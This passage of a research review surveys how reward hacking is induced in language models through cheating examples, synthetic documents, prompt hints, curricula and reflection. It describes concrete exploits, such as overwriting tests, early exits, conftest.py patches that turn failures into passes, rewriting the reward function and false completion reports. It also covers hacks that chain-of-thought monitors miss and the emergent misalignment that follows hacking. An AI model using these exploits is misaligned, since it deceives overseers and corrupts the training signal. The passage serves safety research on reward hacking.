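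After fine-tuning, the models still almost never hacked. The rate rose during reinforcement learning, usually within the first 100 steps. It peaked at 80% to 90% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, neither of which had learned to hack without this preparation. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hacked on 96.3% of problems. When the researchers fine-tuned that model again without the cheating examples and repeated the run, hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the true reward settled at about 0.78, the highest in any condition they tried. The rise in hacking therefore depended on the few cheating examples, not on fine-tuning in general.

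The exposure calculation from the previous section helps explain how so few examples could matter. Khalifa and colleagues used a batch size of 32 with eight rollouts per prompt. If the 32 refers to prompts, each step had 256 rollouts, and a model that cheated as often as its examples did would produce about three hacks per step. Nearly all of these hacks would earn reward, because an overwritten test accepts anything. This exceeds the 1.92 rewarded examples per step at which exploits began to take off in the runs of Lyu and colleagues, which also used 256 responses per step. The examples may also have taught the models to cheat when stuck. If so, a small model would cheat more often than o4-mini because it gets stuck more often, and it would do so on problems where its other rollouts also fail. When one rollout hacks the test and the other seven fail, the hack has an advantage of +2.65.

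Even after the warm start, Llama-3.1-8B almost never hacked, and the hack rates of Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B stayed below 20%. To test whether these models had seen too few hacks in training, Khalifa and colleagues built training sets of 2,000 examples each, in which 5%, 10% or 20% were hacks, and tried them on three small models.

| Model | Eventual hacking rate with 5% hacks (100 examples) | With 10% or 20% hacks (200 or 400 examples) |
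|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | about 80% | about 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | about 40% | 45% to 52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | about 19% | 45% to 52% |

In all three models, hacking started latest with the 5% mixture. The researchers conclude that the share of hacks is the causal factor. But the total was fixed at 2,000 examples, so a larger share also meant more hacks, and this experiment can't separate the two effects. A comparison with the first experiment supports their conclusion better. Llama-3.2-3B stayed below 20% after seeing about 190 hacks among 15,599 examples, but reached about 80% after seeing only 100 among 2,000. However, the larger set also gave the model far more practice at solving the problems honestly, which weakens the comparison.

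A warm start on mixed data may reduce hacking in a model that would have found the exploit on its own. Without a warm start, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct ended up hacking on about 60% of problems, more than it did after training on any of the three mixtures. This is probably because the mixtures, which are 80% to 95% honest examples, teach the model to solve problems as well as to cheat, and it gains nothing by hacking a problem it can solve honestly.

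Examples can teach a model how to carry out an exploit and also make it more willing to do so. In Countdown-Code they probably mostly increased willingness, since any of these models could write a function that returns True. This agrees with EleutherAI's finding that fine-tuning mainly made models more reliable at exploits they could already find when told to look. The willingness to cheat also spread beyond the original trick. After both stages of training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming problems, compared with 3% before any training. On HumanEval, it usually copied expected answers into its code instead of rewriting the test.

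### Synthetic documents

Synthetic document fine-tuning teaches a model facts about an exploit without showing it examples of bad behavior. Researchers write down a few facts, such as that a program can exit before any test has a chance to fail. Another language model then writes tens of thousands of news articles, blog posts and research papers that mention those facts. The model under study trains on these documents by predicting the next word, as it did in its original training. It then goes through a short round of instruction tuning, so that it can follow requests, and finally reinforcement learning on problems whose prompts do not mention the exploits.

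In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used this method to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They needed a model that hacked in the coding environments Anthropic uses to train its products. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had great difficulty getting Claude to find the hacks without documents or prompts. After the prepared model learned to hack, it also tried to sabotage safety research and cooperated with malicious users.

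Outsiders cannot repeat that experiment on Claude. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK government's AI Security Institute reproduced it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They used the same three hacks, which Beigi and colleagues also planted: exiting with a success signal before any test can fail, returning an object that counts as equal to any answer, and adding a conftest.py configuration file that rewrites failed results as passes.

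The researchers generated about 70,000 documents describing these hacks and trained each model on them twice, for a total of about 150 million tokens. The models were Olmo 3, at 7 and 32 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, at 20 and 120 billion. For reinforcement learning, they chose programming-contest problems so hard that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5% of them, so few honest solutions would succeed and compete with a hack. They ran this training twice for each model. Both Olmo models learned to hack in both runs, and neither GPT-OSS model did.

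Even the Olmo runs needed help with exploration. Golechha and colleagues used larger groups of rollouts for the document runs than for the runs with hints in the prompt, so that each prompt had more chances to produce a hack. They also loosened the upper clipping limit, which caps how much credit a token can get for becoming more likely in one update. Even with these more favourable settings, the document runs were less reliable than the hinted runs.

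Tests run between the document stage and reinforcement learning show why. When the researchers asked general questions about reward hacking, the document-trained models named one of the three specific hacks in 25% to 30% of answers, compared with 0% to 7% for the original models. But when the document-trained models faced vulnerable coding problems with no hint, they hacked very rarely, and the original models never did. The documents had taught the models about the hacks but had only raised the baseline frequency from zero, or a rate too small to observe, to a very low rate. Reinforcement learning still had to find and amplify those rare hacks.

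It is unclear why this was enough for Olmo but not for GPT-OSS. One difference is that Golechha and colleagues gave Olmo the documents before any instruction training, but had to use the released version of GPT-OSS, which OpenAI had already finished training. That later training may have made GPT-OSS less likely to use the information in the documents. GPT-OSS could still learn to hack, though. Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B without documents or hints in a different and more varied set of hackable environments, and report that it found its first hacks fairly easily.

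A misconfigured experiment is also evidence that the document-trained models were capable of hacking. In some runs, Golechha and colleagues accidentally gave these models the hints as well, and all four learned to hack. The hints had an effect that the documents alone did not, even though they mostly repeated facts the models had already read. A model can read a fact in its prompt while it writes its answer, but it has to recall a fact it learned from a document.

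Documents can teach a model to hack even when they describe hacking as misaligned. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, by researchers at Meta and Duke University, used 49,152 documents built around seven facts, most of which describe a hack or a kind of hack as misaligned. The researchers trained four models on the documents, then on 50,000 ordinary conversations that didn't mention the hacks, and then ran 500 steps of GRPO with a prompt that didn't mention hacking. All four learned to hack. A control experiment suggests that the documents were responsible. The researchers trained two of the same models with reinforcement learning but without the documents, and gave their passing code to other models as reference material. The other models copied no hacks, presumably because the code contained few or none.

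In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested the opposite message by training Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on roughly 56,000 documents that present hacking as a helpful way for AI systems to show developers where an environment is weak. The model then learned to hack faster and more reliably than the same model without the documents, and nearly every run was hacking after 10 to 15 steps. They credit both the factual content and the positive framing. The framing probably had the larger effect, because the prompt in these runs described the hacks to both versions of the model.

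| Experiment | How the documents presented hacking | Hints in the prompt during reinforcement learning | Which models learned to hack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golechha and colleagues | Neither stressed nor played down a link to misalignment | No | Both Olmo models, neither GPT-OSS model |
| Golechha and colleagues, accidental runs | The same documents | Yes | All four |
| Meta and Duke researchers | As misaligned | No | All four (two Qwen models, Gemma and Llama) |
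| Jose and Stastny | As helpful and aligned | Yes | Llama, in nearly every run |

Documents thus mainly teach a model about the hack, and make it willing to hack only as far as their message encourages it. Knowledge was enough in six of the eight models that had documents and no hints. Once a model hacks occasionally, the reward can make it willing.

### Hints in the prompt

Hints take the least work, because the researcher only adds a passage to the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of every conversation) before starting reinforcement learning. In their passage, Jose and Stastny tell the model that it is in training and that some environments are vulnerable to reward hacks, and they describe two of those hacks with example code for each. The model can then copy the hacks from the prompt, so their baseline frequency can be high from the first step.

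Researchers can vary two parts of a hint separately. The description of the hack tells the model how to do it, and the sentence after it, which can request, permit or forbid hacking, affects the model's willingness. In their main hinted runs, Golechha and colleagues described the three hacks and told the models not to use them. All four models still learned to hack in most settings, although the largest, GPT-OSS-120B, did so less consistently. The researchers also compared descriptions ranging from finished code to vague allusions, and found that detailed explanations in English worked most consistently for Olmo-32B.

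The KL penalty for moving away from the starting model also varied across these runs. Models learned to hack sooner when the penalty was lower. A high penalty hinders exploits that are rare at the start the most, since learning them requires the largest change in the model's output.

The Meta and Duke researchers kept the description fixed and changed only the sentence that followed it. In one version they asked for hacks, in another they said that passing the grading script was the only goal, and in a third they added no comment. In the other two they forbade hacking, and in one of those they added that only dangerously misaligned AIs would do it. In every version, almost all the passing submissions were hacks by the end, most of them early exits. The prohibitions delayed hacking and reduced it modestly. Golechha and colleagues found a similar ordering of prompts with Olmo-7B, which hacked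 soonest when asked to and still learned to hack under all six wordings they tried.

This is further evidence that a warm start doesn't have to make the model willing to hack. A prohibition makes the model less likely to hack in a given rollout, but as long as it still hacks in some rollouts and earns reward, training reinforces disobeying the prohibition. If this is right, a prohibition strict enough to keep hacks out of every rollout would work. This partly worked in Countdown-Code, where an added instruction not to tamper with the test kept hacking below 20% in a model that had already had the warm start. But under the stricter of two such instructions, the model also stopped solving problems, and its true reward fell to zero.

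A hint stays in the prompt throughout training, so the learned behaviour may depend on it. Khalifa and colleagues told two of their prepared models during training that the environment had a loophole and how to use it. The models hacked at rates near 100%, but when the researchers removed the hint at test time, hacking almost disappeared. These models would be nearly useless as model organisms of hacking in ordinary use, because they had learned something closer to following an instruction. The hint's wording probably matters, since it practically invited the models to cheat. A model that learned to hack despite a prohibition was not following an instruction, so there is less reason to expect its hacking to stop when the prompt changes.

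### What the preparation leaves in the model

A model taught to exploit its reward may use a different exploit from one that discovers its own. Khalifa and colleagues compared two of their hacking models in detail. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had the warm start, cheated almost exclusively by rewriting the test. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to hack through reinforcement learning alone, always changed the target and never the test. On the problem with the target of 57, it calculated that 96 + 83 + 6 − 10 = 175 and changed the target to 175.

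The researchers conclude that the examples taught a specific way of cheating as well as a readiness to cheat. This is plausible, because the prepared model used the same trick as o4-mini. But the two models also differ in size, so we can't tell from this comparison which difference was responsible. Comparing the same model with and without preparation would be a cleaner test, but that is difficult here because the 7B model didn't hack at all without preparation.

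When documents describe several exploits, models trained on them can end up favoring different ones. All four models in the Meta and Duke experiments trained on the same corpus about the same three hacks, yet Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3.1-8B came to favor the early exit, while Qwen2.5-Coder-14B favored the conftest.py file. The smaller Qwen model started using the early exit later and used it less. The documents seem to have determined the range of hacks the models used, while something about each model, perhaps how naturally it writes each kind of code, seems to have determined which one it favored.

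The type of warm start also affects whether a model acknowledges hacking in its written reasoning, which many monitoring methods rely on. The Meta and Duke researchers used a judge model to classify whether the reasoning acknowledged each confirmed hack. Gemma acknowledged 89% to 100% of its hacks when it had learned them from hints, even when hacking was prohibited, but none when it had learned them from documents. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B acknowledged about 70% of its hacks when it had learned of them from documents, compared with 98% when the prompt requested them and 2% when the prompt described them without comment.

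A researcher testing a monitor on the hinted Gemma would therefore conclude that reading the reasoning catches nearly every exploit, while one testing it on the document-trained Gemma would conclude that it catches none. Neither result shows how open a model would be about an exploit it had found by itself. The wording of a prohibition can also produce a new kind of excuse. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B often claimed that its early exit was there to prevent reward hacking, although it correctly identified the same code as a reward hack when the researchers asked about it in general terms.

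For research on emergent misalignment, the most serious worry is that the warm start may cause the effect under study. MacDiarmid and colleagues reported that the documents did not raise their model's misalignment score before reinforcement learning, but Golechha and colleagues found that the documents alone raised the score in two of their four models, Olmo-32B and GPT-OSS-120B. Golechha and colleagues trained only on synthetic documents at that stage, whereas MacDiarmid and colleagues mixed theirs with ordinary text, so the difference in dose is an obvious possible explanation.

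Jose and Stastny tested that explanation and found no support for it. Their documents also raised misalignment before reinforcement learning, and diluting them to 1% of the training text left the misalignment score slightly higher, if anything. Nearly all of the increase came from one test, in which the model learns that a system for detecting misalignment is coming and can use blackmail to stop it. The rate of bad behaviour on that test rose from about 0% to about 90%. Without that test, the documents raised the overall score only from 0.265 to 0.298. Others have criticised the scenario as unrealistic.

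Reinforcement learning then widened the difference. With the blackmail test still excluded, learning to hack raised the misalignment score of the document-trained model by 0.134, to 0.432, and that of the ordinary model by 0.033, to 0.298. Subtracting the misalignment measured after document training from the final score would not remove the documents' influence, because they also changed how the model responded to the later training. Although the documents praised hacking, Jose and Stastny suspect that they strengthened a link between hacking and bad behaviour that the model had already learned from its original training data.

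A second experiment shows more directly that what documents say can later appear in a model's behavior. They wrote about 19,000 documents claiming that AI systems which hack their rewards also tend to be consequentialists, who judge actions by their outcomes. Learning to hack doesn't normally change how this model reasons about ethics. But when it was trained on the documents and then learned to hack, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often than after either step alone. If a corpus describes models that hack their rewards as dangerous, a model that learns to hack may start to behave dangerously, and an experimenter could mistake that for a natural consequence of hacking.

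Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and Kimi K2.5 without documents, using only reinforcement learning with a curriculum to encourage exploration. Both models became frequent hackers, but their scores on the misalignment tests of MacDiarmid and colleagues stayed around zero, except on one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. One explanation they consider is that the documents teach the model a single concept of reward hacking, tied to a malicious character, whereas a model that finds hacks by itself learns a collection of tricks. The main objection, which they also raise, is that Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute both saw some misalignment in runs with hints and no documents. Documents therefore can't be necessary for the effect, though a hint that names and describes reward hacking could supply the same concept. The environments, hacks and training settings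 also differed, so comparing the studies can't show how much of the misalignment the warm start explains.

### Contamination that nobody planned

One reply to these worries is that real training data already contains such material. Khalifa and colleagues asked o4-mini for solutions without asking it to cheat, and the hacks still passed their standard filtering. Developers routinely train smaller models on the output of larger ones, so a model in an ordinary pipeline could get the same warm start without anyone intending it. Golechha and colleagues similarly argue that articles about reward hacking could easily end up in a model's training text, and may already have done so. If future models learn to hack this way, a model trained on such material before reinforcement learning resembles them more closely than one that starts from clean data.

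The reply is strongest for Countdown-Code, where the contamination happened. But even there, the fine-tuning examples were an unusually close match for the reinforcement learning, with the same task and the same two files. In a commercial pipeline, the hacks in the fine-tuning data would often belong to other environments, and Khalifa and colleagues did not test whether such hacks would become common during reinforcement learning in a new one. They did test fine-tuned models on HumanEval. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B cheated in only 3% of the solutions that passed the visible tests, and the rate rose to 17% after reinforcement learning on the original task.

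The document experiments are less realistic. No natural body of text consists of 70,000 documents about three ways of defeating one testing program. Golechha and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline isn't entirely realistic, since they did not dilute the documents with other text and followed them with only brief instruction tuning. MacDiarmid and colleagues used 99% dilution, which is closer to a plausible leak, though one document in a hundred is still a lot of writing on a narrow subject.

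How much realism matters depends on the experiment's purpose. A researcher studying what a model does once it hacks, or whether a monitor catches it, may accept a warm start that resembles a likely accident. But a researcher measuring how long a model would take to find a flaw that nobody has written about can't use examples or descriptions of that flaw, because they would reveal it to the model.

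## Training through a sequence of easier exploits

A researcher who doesn't want to show the model a finished exploit can first train it on easier tasks, each chosen to prepare it for the next. *Curriculum Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains* (Narvekar, Peng and colleagues, 2020) defines a curriculum, in its most general form, as a graph whose arrows show which experience should come before which. Most curricula are just a list of tasks that ends with the target task. The paper's example is a children's version of chess that begins with only pawns on a five-by-five board, adds the king, and works up to the full game. The designer has to create the intermediate tasks, order them and decide when the learner moves on, usually when its performance stops improving.

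The early tasks can teach one part of an exploit, offer an easier exploit of the same kind, or start the model with most of the work already done.

### How staging shortens the wait

The exploit discussed earlier requires a model to locate the file of expected outputs, read it, and write code that returns those outputs. If each move has a 1% chance of occurring and each training step uses 512 rollouts, the first success takes about 1,950 steps.

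Now suppose the researcher builds two preliminary tasks, one that rewards locating the file and one that rewards reading it. In the first task, the model succeeds about five times per training step on average, and fewer than 1% of steps have no successes. Once the model locates the file almost every time, reading it is the only rare move left in the second task, and it also occurs about five times per step. The original task then requires only one new move, so the total wait is the sum of the waits for the three moves instead of their product.

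One rewarded example is rarely enough for a model to learn an exploit. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, an exploit earned reward between 234 and 804 times before its frequency rose sharply. At about five rewarded examples per step, each move would take 46 to 157 steps, and all three would take roughly 140 to 470. Without stages, collecting even 234 examples of the full exploit would take more than 450,000 steps. The totals depend on the model and the learning rate, but their ratio, about 3,300 to 1, depends only on the probabilities.

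This calculation favors the curriculum because it assumes that each stage has its own reward, whereas the original environment rewards only the finished exploit. Someone therefore has to know the exploit's parts and write a task that rewards each one.

A curriculum also relies on each stage raising the chance of learning the next. Narvekar and colleagues warn of negative transfer, in which training on an earlier task hurts performance on a later one. This can happen with exploits when the easy one still works on the later task. The model can then earn full reward with it on every attempt, and under GRPO a harder exploit that earns the same reward has no advantage. The researcher has to close the easy loophole before training can reinforce the harder exploit.

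Finally, the model must not forget the early moves. If it still makes each of the first two in 90% of rollouts, the last stage produces about four complete exploits per step. At 50% it produces 1.3, and at 20% only one every five steps. If both moves fall back to 1%, the curriculum has not helped. In this example, training on the later tasks reinforces the earlier moves because the model can't earn the reward without them, but a curriculum whose tasks merely resemble each other lacks this safeguard.

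How much time and effort a curriculum saves also depends on what is counted. Narvekar and colleagues distinguish weak transfer, which leaves out the time spent on the earlier tasks, from strong transfer, which includes it. Weak transfer is enough for a researcher who only needs a model that hacks. Someone estimating how soon a model would find the exploit in ordinary training should include the time spent on the earlier tasks. They should also include the effort of designing the stages, which evaluations of curricula usually leave out.

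### Starting close to the reward

A reverse curriculum avoids intermediate rewards by changing where each attempt starts. In the running example, the model would first start with the file's contents already in view, so it would only have to write the code. Later it would start with the file located but unread, and finally from the normal starting point. At every stage it would earn the same reward as in the original task.

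*Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning* (Florensa, Held and colleagues, 2017) developed the method for simulated robots. The tasks included placing a ring on a tight-fitting peg and inserting a key into a lock and turning it. The researchers gave the algorithm one state in which the task was complete. The algorithm took short bursts of random actions from that state to find nearby starting points. It then kept the "good starts", from which the robot succeeded between 10% and 90% of the time, and looked for new starting points around them.

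That range would also suit GRPO. At a 10% success rate, about 81% of groups of sixteen rollouts contain both a success and a failure, so the algorithm can learn from them, compared with only 15% of groups at a 1% success rate. Florensa and colleagues also drew about a third of the starting points from earlier stages to prevent forgetting.

Robots trained from starting points spread over the whole area reached the goal in about 10% of attempts on the ring task and 2% on the key task, mostly when the ring started on the peg or the key started nearly in place. With the reverse curriculum, the robots learned to succeed from far away. Growing the curriculum from all previous starting points, rather than only the good ones, also worked but was slower.

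The method requires that random actions can lead back from the goal to the normal starting point, which is reasonable for a robot arm but not for code. Random keystrokes will not turn a working exploit back into an empty file through useful half-finished versions. A recording of one success supplies these intermediate states directly, so random actions don't have to produce them.

Salimans and Chen (2018), in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration*, used a recorded demonstration to train an agent on an Atari game in which random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. To reach the first key, the player must climb down a ladder, a rope and another ladder, jump over a skull and climb a third ladder. The researchers recorded about 15 minutes of play, using a tool that let them rewind their mistakes, and started the agent near the end of the recording. When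 at least 20% of its attempts matched the recorded score for the rest of the game, they moved the starting point earlier in the recording.

The first test of the idea was a toy problem with N states in a row, where one of two actions leads forward and the other ends the attempt. An agent that starts from the beginning needs on the order of 2^N steps to find the reward at the end, while the reverse curriculum needs on the order of N². For 20 states, that is about a million steps compared with 400, ignoring constant factors.

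On the real game the agent scored 74,500, compared with 71,500 in the recording. It picked up extra diamonds and used a key that reappears after a while, a feature the researchers hadn't known about. A reverse curriculum thus need not tie a model to the demonstrated method, because the demonstration sets only the starting point and the reward determines what the model learns. In Countdown-Code, by contrast, the model that learned from examples cheated almost exclusively in the way its teacher had. This is an argument for using a reverse curriculum rather than fine-tuning on examples to get a model that discovers its own exploits, though an exploit the researcher had to record first doesn't count as the model's discovery.

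The result also took two weeks on 128 GPUs, so Salimans and Chen could not repeat it to measure its reliability. The method worked much less well on two other games, Gravitar and Pitfall. The starting points in any one round may also be unrepresentative. Chiu, Lee and colleagues (2021) warn in *Parallelized Reverse Curriculum Generation* that this can make the learner overfit to those points or slow the move backwards.

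A trainer can easily restart a language model partway through a problem by putting the first part of a solution in the context and letting the model finish it. *Training Large Language Models for Reasoning through Reverse Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this with correct solutions to reasoning problems and rewards only the final answer. *RL for Reasoning by Adaptively Revealing Rationales* (2025) reports that models trained on partly revealed solutions learned problems that neither supervised training nor ordinary reinforcement learning could solve even partially. It also cites an earlier study by Havrilla and colleagues, in which moving the starting point back did not help models find solutions that the fine-tuned model they started from could not find.

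The schedule may explain the difference. The successful method adapts how much of the solution it reveals, and Salimans and Chen found that adjusting the starting point to the agent's progress was crucial. A model that has practised continuing other people's partial solutions may also struggle to continue its own. *Depth Before Breadth* (2026) addresses this in language-model agents with a second stage of training. Once the agent can solve most tasks from their original start, training extends beyond the reference solutions to situations that the agent reaches by itself.

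All of these systems learned legitimate tasks. With exploits, the opening words of a recorded example also act as a hint. A model that learns to finish the hack may have learned to follow whatever is in its context, much as some models hacked only while the prompt described the loophole. Testing the trained model from the normal start, without the supplied opening, would reveal this.

### Reflection as a way to find exploits

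The stages of a curriculum can also be separate tasks with separate exploits. In 2024, Denison and colleagues built such a curriculum for language models, with five tasks that get harder and require more serious misbehaviour. Models trained on the earlier tasks sometimes tampered with their own reward function, but the researchers speculated that this behaviour might be too complex for a model to discover by exploration.

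In *Honesty to Subterfuge*, McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024) tested that speculation with OpenAI models that had been through ordinary safety training. They used nearly the same five tasks, but replaced questions about politics with questions about philosophy to comply with OpenAI's fine-tuning policy.

| Task | What the user asks for | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | An opinion on a philosophical question, after describing their own view | Agreeing with the user |
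| Tool-use flattery | A rating of their poems, which are deliberately bad | A score of at least 3 out of 5 |
| Nudged rubric modification | Confirmation that a checklist is complete, which it isn't; a note in the file warns that the user will double-check | Reporting that it is complete |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | The same, without the note in the file | Reporting that it is complete |
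| Reward tampering | The number of training episodes so far, which no file contains | Rewriting the reward function to return a positive value |

In the two rubric tasks, a false report is enough to earn the reward, although the task names suggest something more dramatic. The researchers tracked separately whether the model also altered the checklist to hide the false report.

In their first experiment, McKee-Reid and colleagues didn't update the model's weights. They let the model attempt a task, showed it its reward and, if the reward was too low, asked it to reflect on how to do better and try again. The earlier attempts and reflections stayed in the context. They call this method in-context reinforcement learning.

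McKee-Reid and colleagues report that on the insubordinate rubric task, GPT-4o mini never gamed the checklist in 10,240 single attempts but did so in about 2% of 512 rollouts with reflection. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain the difference. The single-attempt results put the true rate below about 0.03% with 95% confidence, so even a rollout with ten independent attempts would succeed less than 0.3% of the time. In single attempts, GPT-4o gamed the checklist 0.2% of the time and o1-mini 1.1%. Reflection raised the rate for the stronger models to as much as 97%, though the researchers ran only 32 rollouts for each of the two o1 models.

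Reflection helps here because the model can use information from a failed attempt. On the rubric tasks, the model must write either "True" or "False" to a file. If it honestly writes "False" and receives a reward of −1, it can easily work out that "True" would score higher. Ordinary reinforcement learning gets no signal from a group of rollouts that all fail, but a model that can read its own low score can reason from it. On the reward-tampering task, a low score gives the model no reason to look for the reward function, and reflection alone never led GPT-4o or GPT-4o mini to tamper with it.

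Work on honest tasks supports this explanation. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) models reflection mathematically as diagnosing where a failed attempt went wrong, which is a smaller problem than constructing a correct solution from scratch. On a gameable task, the step diagnosed as the mistake is the honest one.

*DecompGym* (2026) compared retries with reflection to fresh attempts on problems in which language models design optimisation algorithms. Of 119 cases in which the first attempt failed, a retry with reflection solved 94 and a fresh attempt solved 67. But 43 of the 59 unsuccessful reflection retries failed because the solution missed its target value, and the feedback for those included no detail beyond the miss. Reflection retries also included the previous program, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of reflecting.

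The models that McKee-Reid and colleagues tested are now old, but newer ones still show the behaviour. *COBALT* (2026) gave recent models incorrect test cases as feedback over several turns of coding and found that they often abandoned correct programs to satisfy the tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested models including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro and found that when a model keeps a memory across games, hacking tends to recur once it has started. One chance discovery can therefore affect many later attempts without any training.

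Training can then make the discovery permanent. In *R³L* (2026), a reinforcement learning method for solving tasks legitimately, the model analyses its failed attempt, returns to the step where it went wrong and uses the analysis to try again. If the retry succeeds, the model trains on it with the analysis removed, so it learns to succeed without reflecting first. *Reflect, Retry, Reward* (2025) instead reinforces only the words of the reflection that turned a failure into a success. In an environment with a loophole, *R³L* would teach the model the exploit that its reflection found, while *Reflect, Retry, Reward* would teach it to reflect in ways that lead to such exploits.

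### Training on the five tasks

McKee-Reid and colleagues also compared single attempts with reflection as sources of training data. They used expert iteration, a simple form of reinforcement learning in which a model generates many attempts and is then trained with supervised fine-tuning on those that scored above a threshold. They ran one round on each of the first four tasks, starting each round from the model produced by the previous one, and held out reward tampering as a test. If a task produced fewer than 10 successes, they stopped the run.

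Both methods had the same budget of output tokens for each task. With reflection, the model could make up to five attempts per rollout, and only the successful attempt went into the training set. After training, the researchers tested the model without reflection. They repeated the curriculum three times with each method, using GPT-4o mini throughout.

| Task | Output tokens | Successes from single attempts (runs 1, 2, 3) | Successes with reflection (runs 1, 2, 3) |
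|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical sycophancy | 100,000 | 336, 310, 282 | 91, 81, 71 |
| Tool-use flattery | 500,000 | 20, 10, 59 | 70, 56, 35 |
| Nudged rubric modification | 1,500,000 | stopped, stopped, 19 | 12, 45, 5 (stopped) |
| Insubordinate rubric modification | 100,000 | not reached, not reached, 342 | 78, 144, not reached |

Two of the three single-attempt runs stalled at the third task, and so did one of the reflection runs. On the easy first task, reflection produced only about a quarter as many examples as single attempts, because it used tokens on thinking the model didn't need. The extra thinking was worthwhile on the second task, where reflection produced an average of 54 examples, compared with 30 for single attempts.

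A run's progress seems to have depended on its number of flattery examples. The three runs that got past the third task had 56, 59 and 70, and the three that stalled had 10, 20 and 35. This pattern holds across both methods, so reflection may have helped partly by supplying more examples at the second stage. With only six runs, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. It is also possible that models already more willing to please after the first task produced both more flattery and more false reports.

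In the third single-attempt run, the model used up to 1.5 million output tokens to produce 19 successes on the nudged task, or about 79,000 tokens per success. The original model had never succeeded on the insubordinate task in 10,240 attempts. After fine-tuning on the 19 successes, it succeeded on that task 342 times within a budget of 100,000 tokens, or about 290 tokens per success. This is good evidence that a handful of examples can make a rare exploit common. But because the two tasks are almost identical, it is weak evidence that learning one exploit helps a model find a different one.

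Reward tampering is a better test of that, since it requires a new exploit. It occurred in two of the three reflection runs and in none of the single-attempt runs. The original model had never tampered in 10,240 attempts, so the training probably had an effect. In one transcript, the model reasoned that it could change the reward function to raise its score, then replaced the function with one that always returned 10.

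The comparison between the two methods is much weaker. Even if the method made no difference, both of the tampering runs, out of six in total, would fall in the reflection group one time in five. Only one of the three single-attempt runs finished the curriculum, compared with two reflection runs. That single-attempt run had the most training examples of any run, 702 compared with 251 and 326, so a shortage of examples overall can't explain why it didn't tamper. Perhaps the examples that followed a reflection contained more explicit reasoning about the reward. McKee-Reid and colleagues noticed that the models' reasoning became markedly more misaligned after this training, but they did not test whether that caused the tampering.

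McKee-Reid and colleagues are cautious about what their experiment implies for commercial training. They used one small model and default fine-tuning settings, and tampering was very rare even where it occurred. The tasks also rewarded only gaming, so every training example was an exploit. In ordinary training, most rewarded attempts would be honest and would compete with the exploits. McKee-Reid and colleagues point out that Denison and colleagues got similar results in a version of their curriculum that partly corrected this by mixing in training for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour.

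In some of the rubric-task attempts counted as gaming, the model tried to complete the unfinished checklist items, even though it was too late to do so according to the prompt. Training on those attempts might teach misplaced helpfulness more than deceit.

### Skill or disposition

If the curriculum caused the tampering, it could have done so in two ways. The model may have become better at searching a file system, reading a file and writing a value to another. Every task after the first requires these steps, and tampering requires much the same ones. Or the model may have acquired a general disposition to do whatever scores well, honest or not, which would carry over to tasks that have no steps in common. The staged calculation applies only to the first case, because it assumes that each task teaches a part of the final exploit. A general disposition would raise the rate of many exploits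 at once, including ones the researcher never planned.

Several later results suggest that a disposition can transfer. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to game coding tasks and found that sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%, although nothing had rewarded it. Training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. The two behaviours have no obvious skill in common. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes similar work from 2025, in which fine-tuning on many low-stakes hacks led to hacking in new settings and sometimes to unrelated harmful behaviour.

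A model inclined to cheat still needs the skill to do it. The models that Khalifa and colleagues trained to cheat at an arithmetic game also cheated on LeetCode problems, but less often than on the easier HumanEval problems. The researchers think the harder problems made the hacks harder to carry out.

Comparisons between released models have the same problem. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) tested four pairs of open models, with one model from before and one from after reinforcement learning for reasoning, in eight settings where a model could score well by doing something unintended. In every pair, the trained model did so more often, by 32% to 170%. The average increase was 301% in the coding settings and 43% in the others.

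Part of the increase reflects greater ability, because before training some models made too little progress in the more complicated settings, such as a data-entry task, to hack them. The smaller increase outside coding is probably better evidence of a disposition to hack, because several of those settings, such as choosing between two answers, require almost no skill. Even this increase doesn't prove that the models learned to hack during training, since practice at honest reasoning might also make a model more likely to notice what a scoring rule rewards.

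Separating the two explanations requires training groups of models that differ in only one of them. Jose and Stastny provide part of the template. As a control for their hacking models, they trained others in the same coding environment with every loophole closed, so that the models got similar practice but never earned anything by cheating. Applied to the five-task curriculum, the full design would have four groups:

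| Training before the target exploit | Practises the file skills | Rewards gaming |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| File tasks that only honest work can pass | Yes | No |
| Sycophancy in multiple-choice questions | No | Yes |
| The gameable file tasks | Yes | Yes |

Each group would get the same number of training examples and then face the same target exploit. The researcher would measure how often each model tries the exploit at the start and how long it takes to spread, and would also ask each model to carry it out. If honest file tasks made the exploit appear as early as gameable ones did, skill would be the likely cause. If sycophancy training made it appear earlier without making the model better at carrying it out on request, the cause would be a disposition. McKee-Reid and colleagues measured the untrained model and the full curriculum, and tested their models after each task,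 so they had part of the sycophancy group. They had no group that practised the file tasks honestly, so it is unclear how much of the tampering came from learning to edit files.

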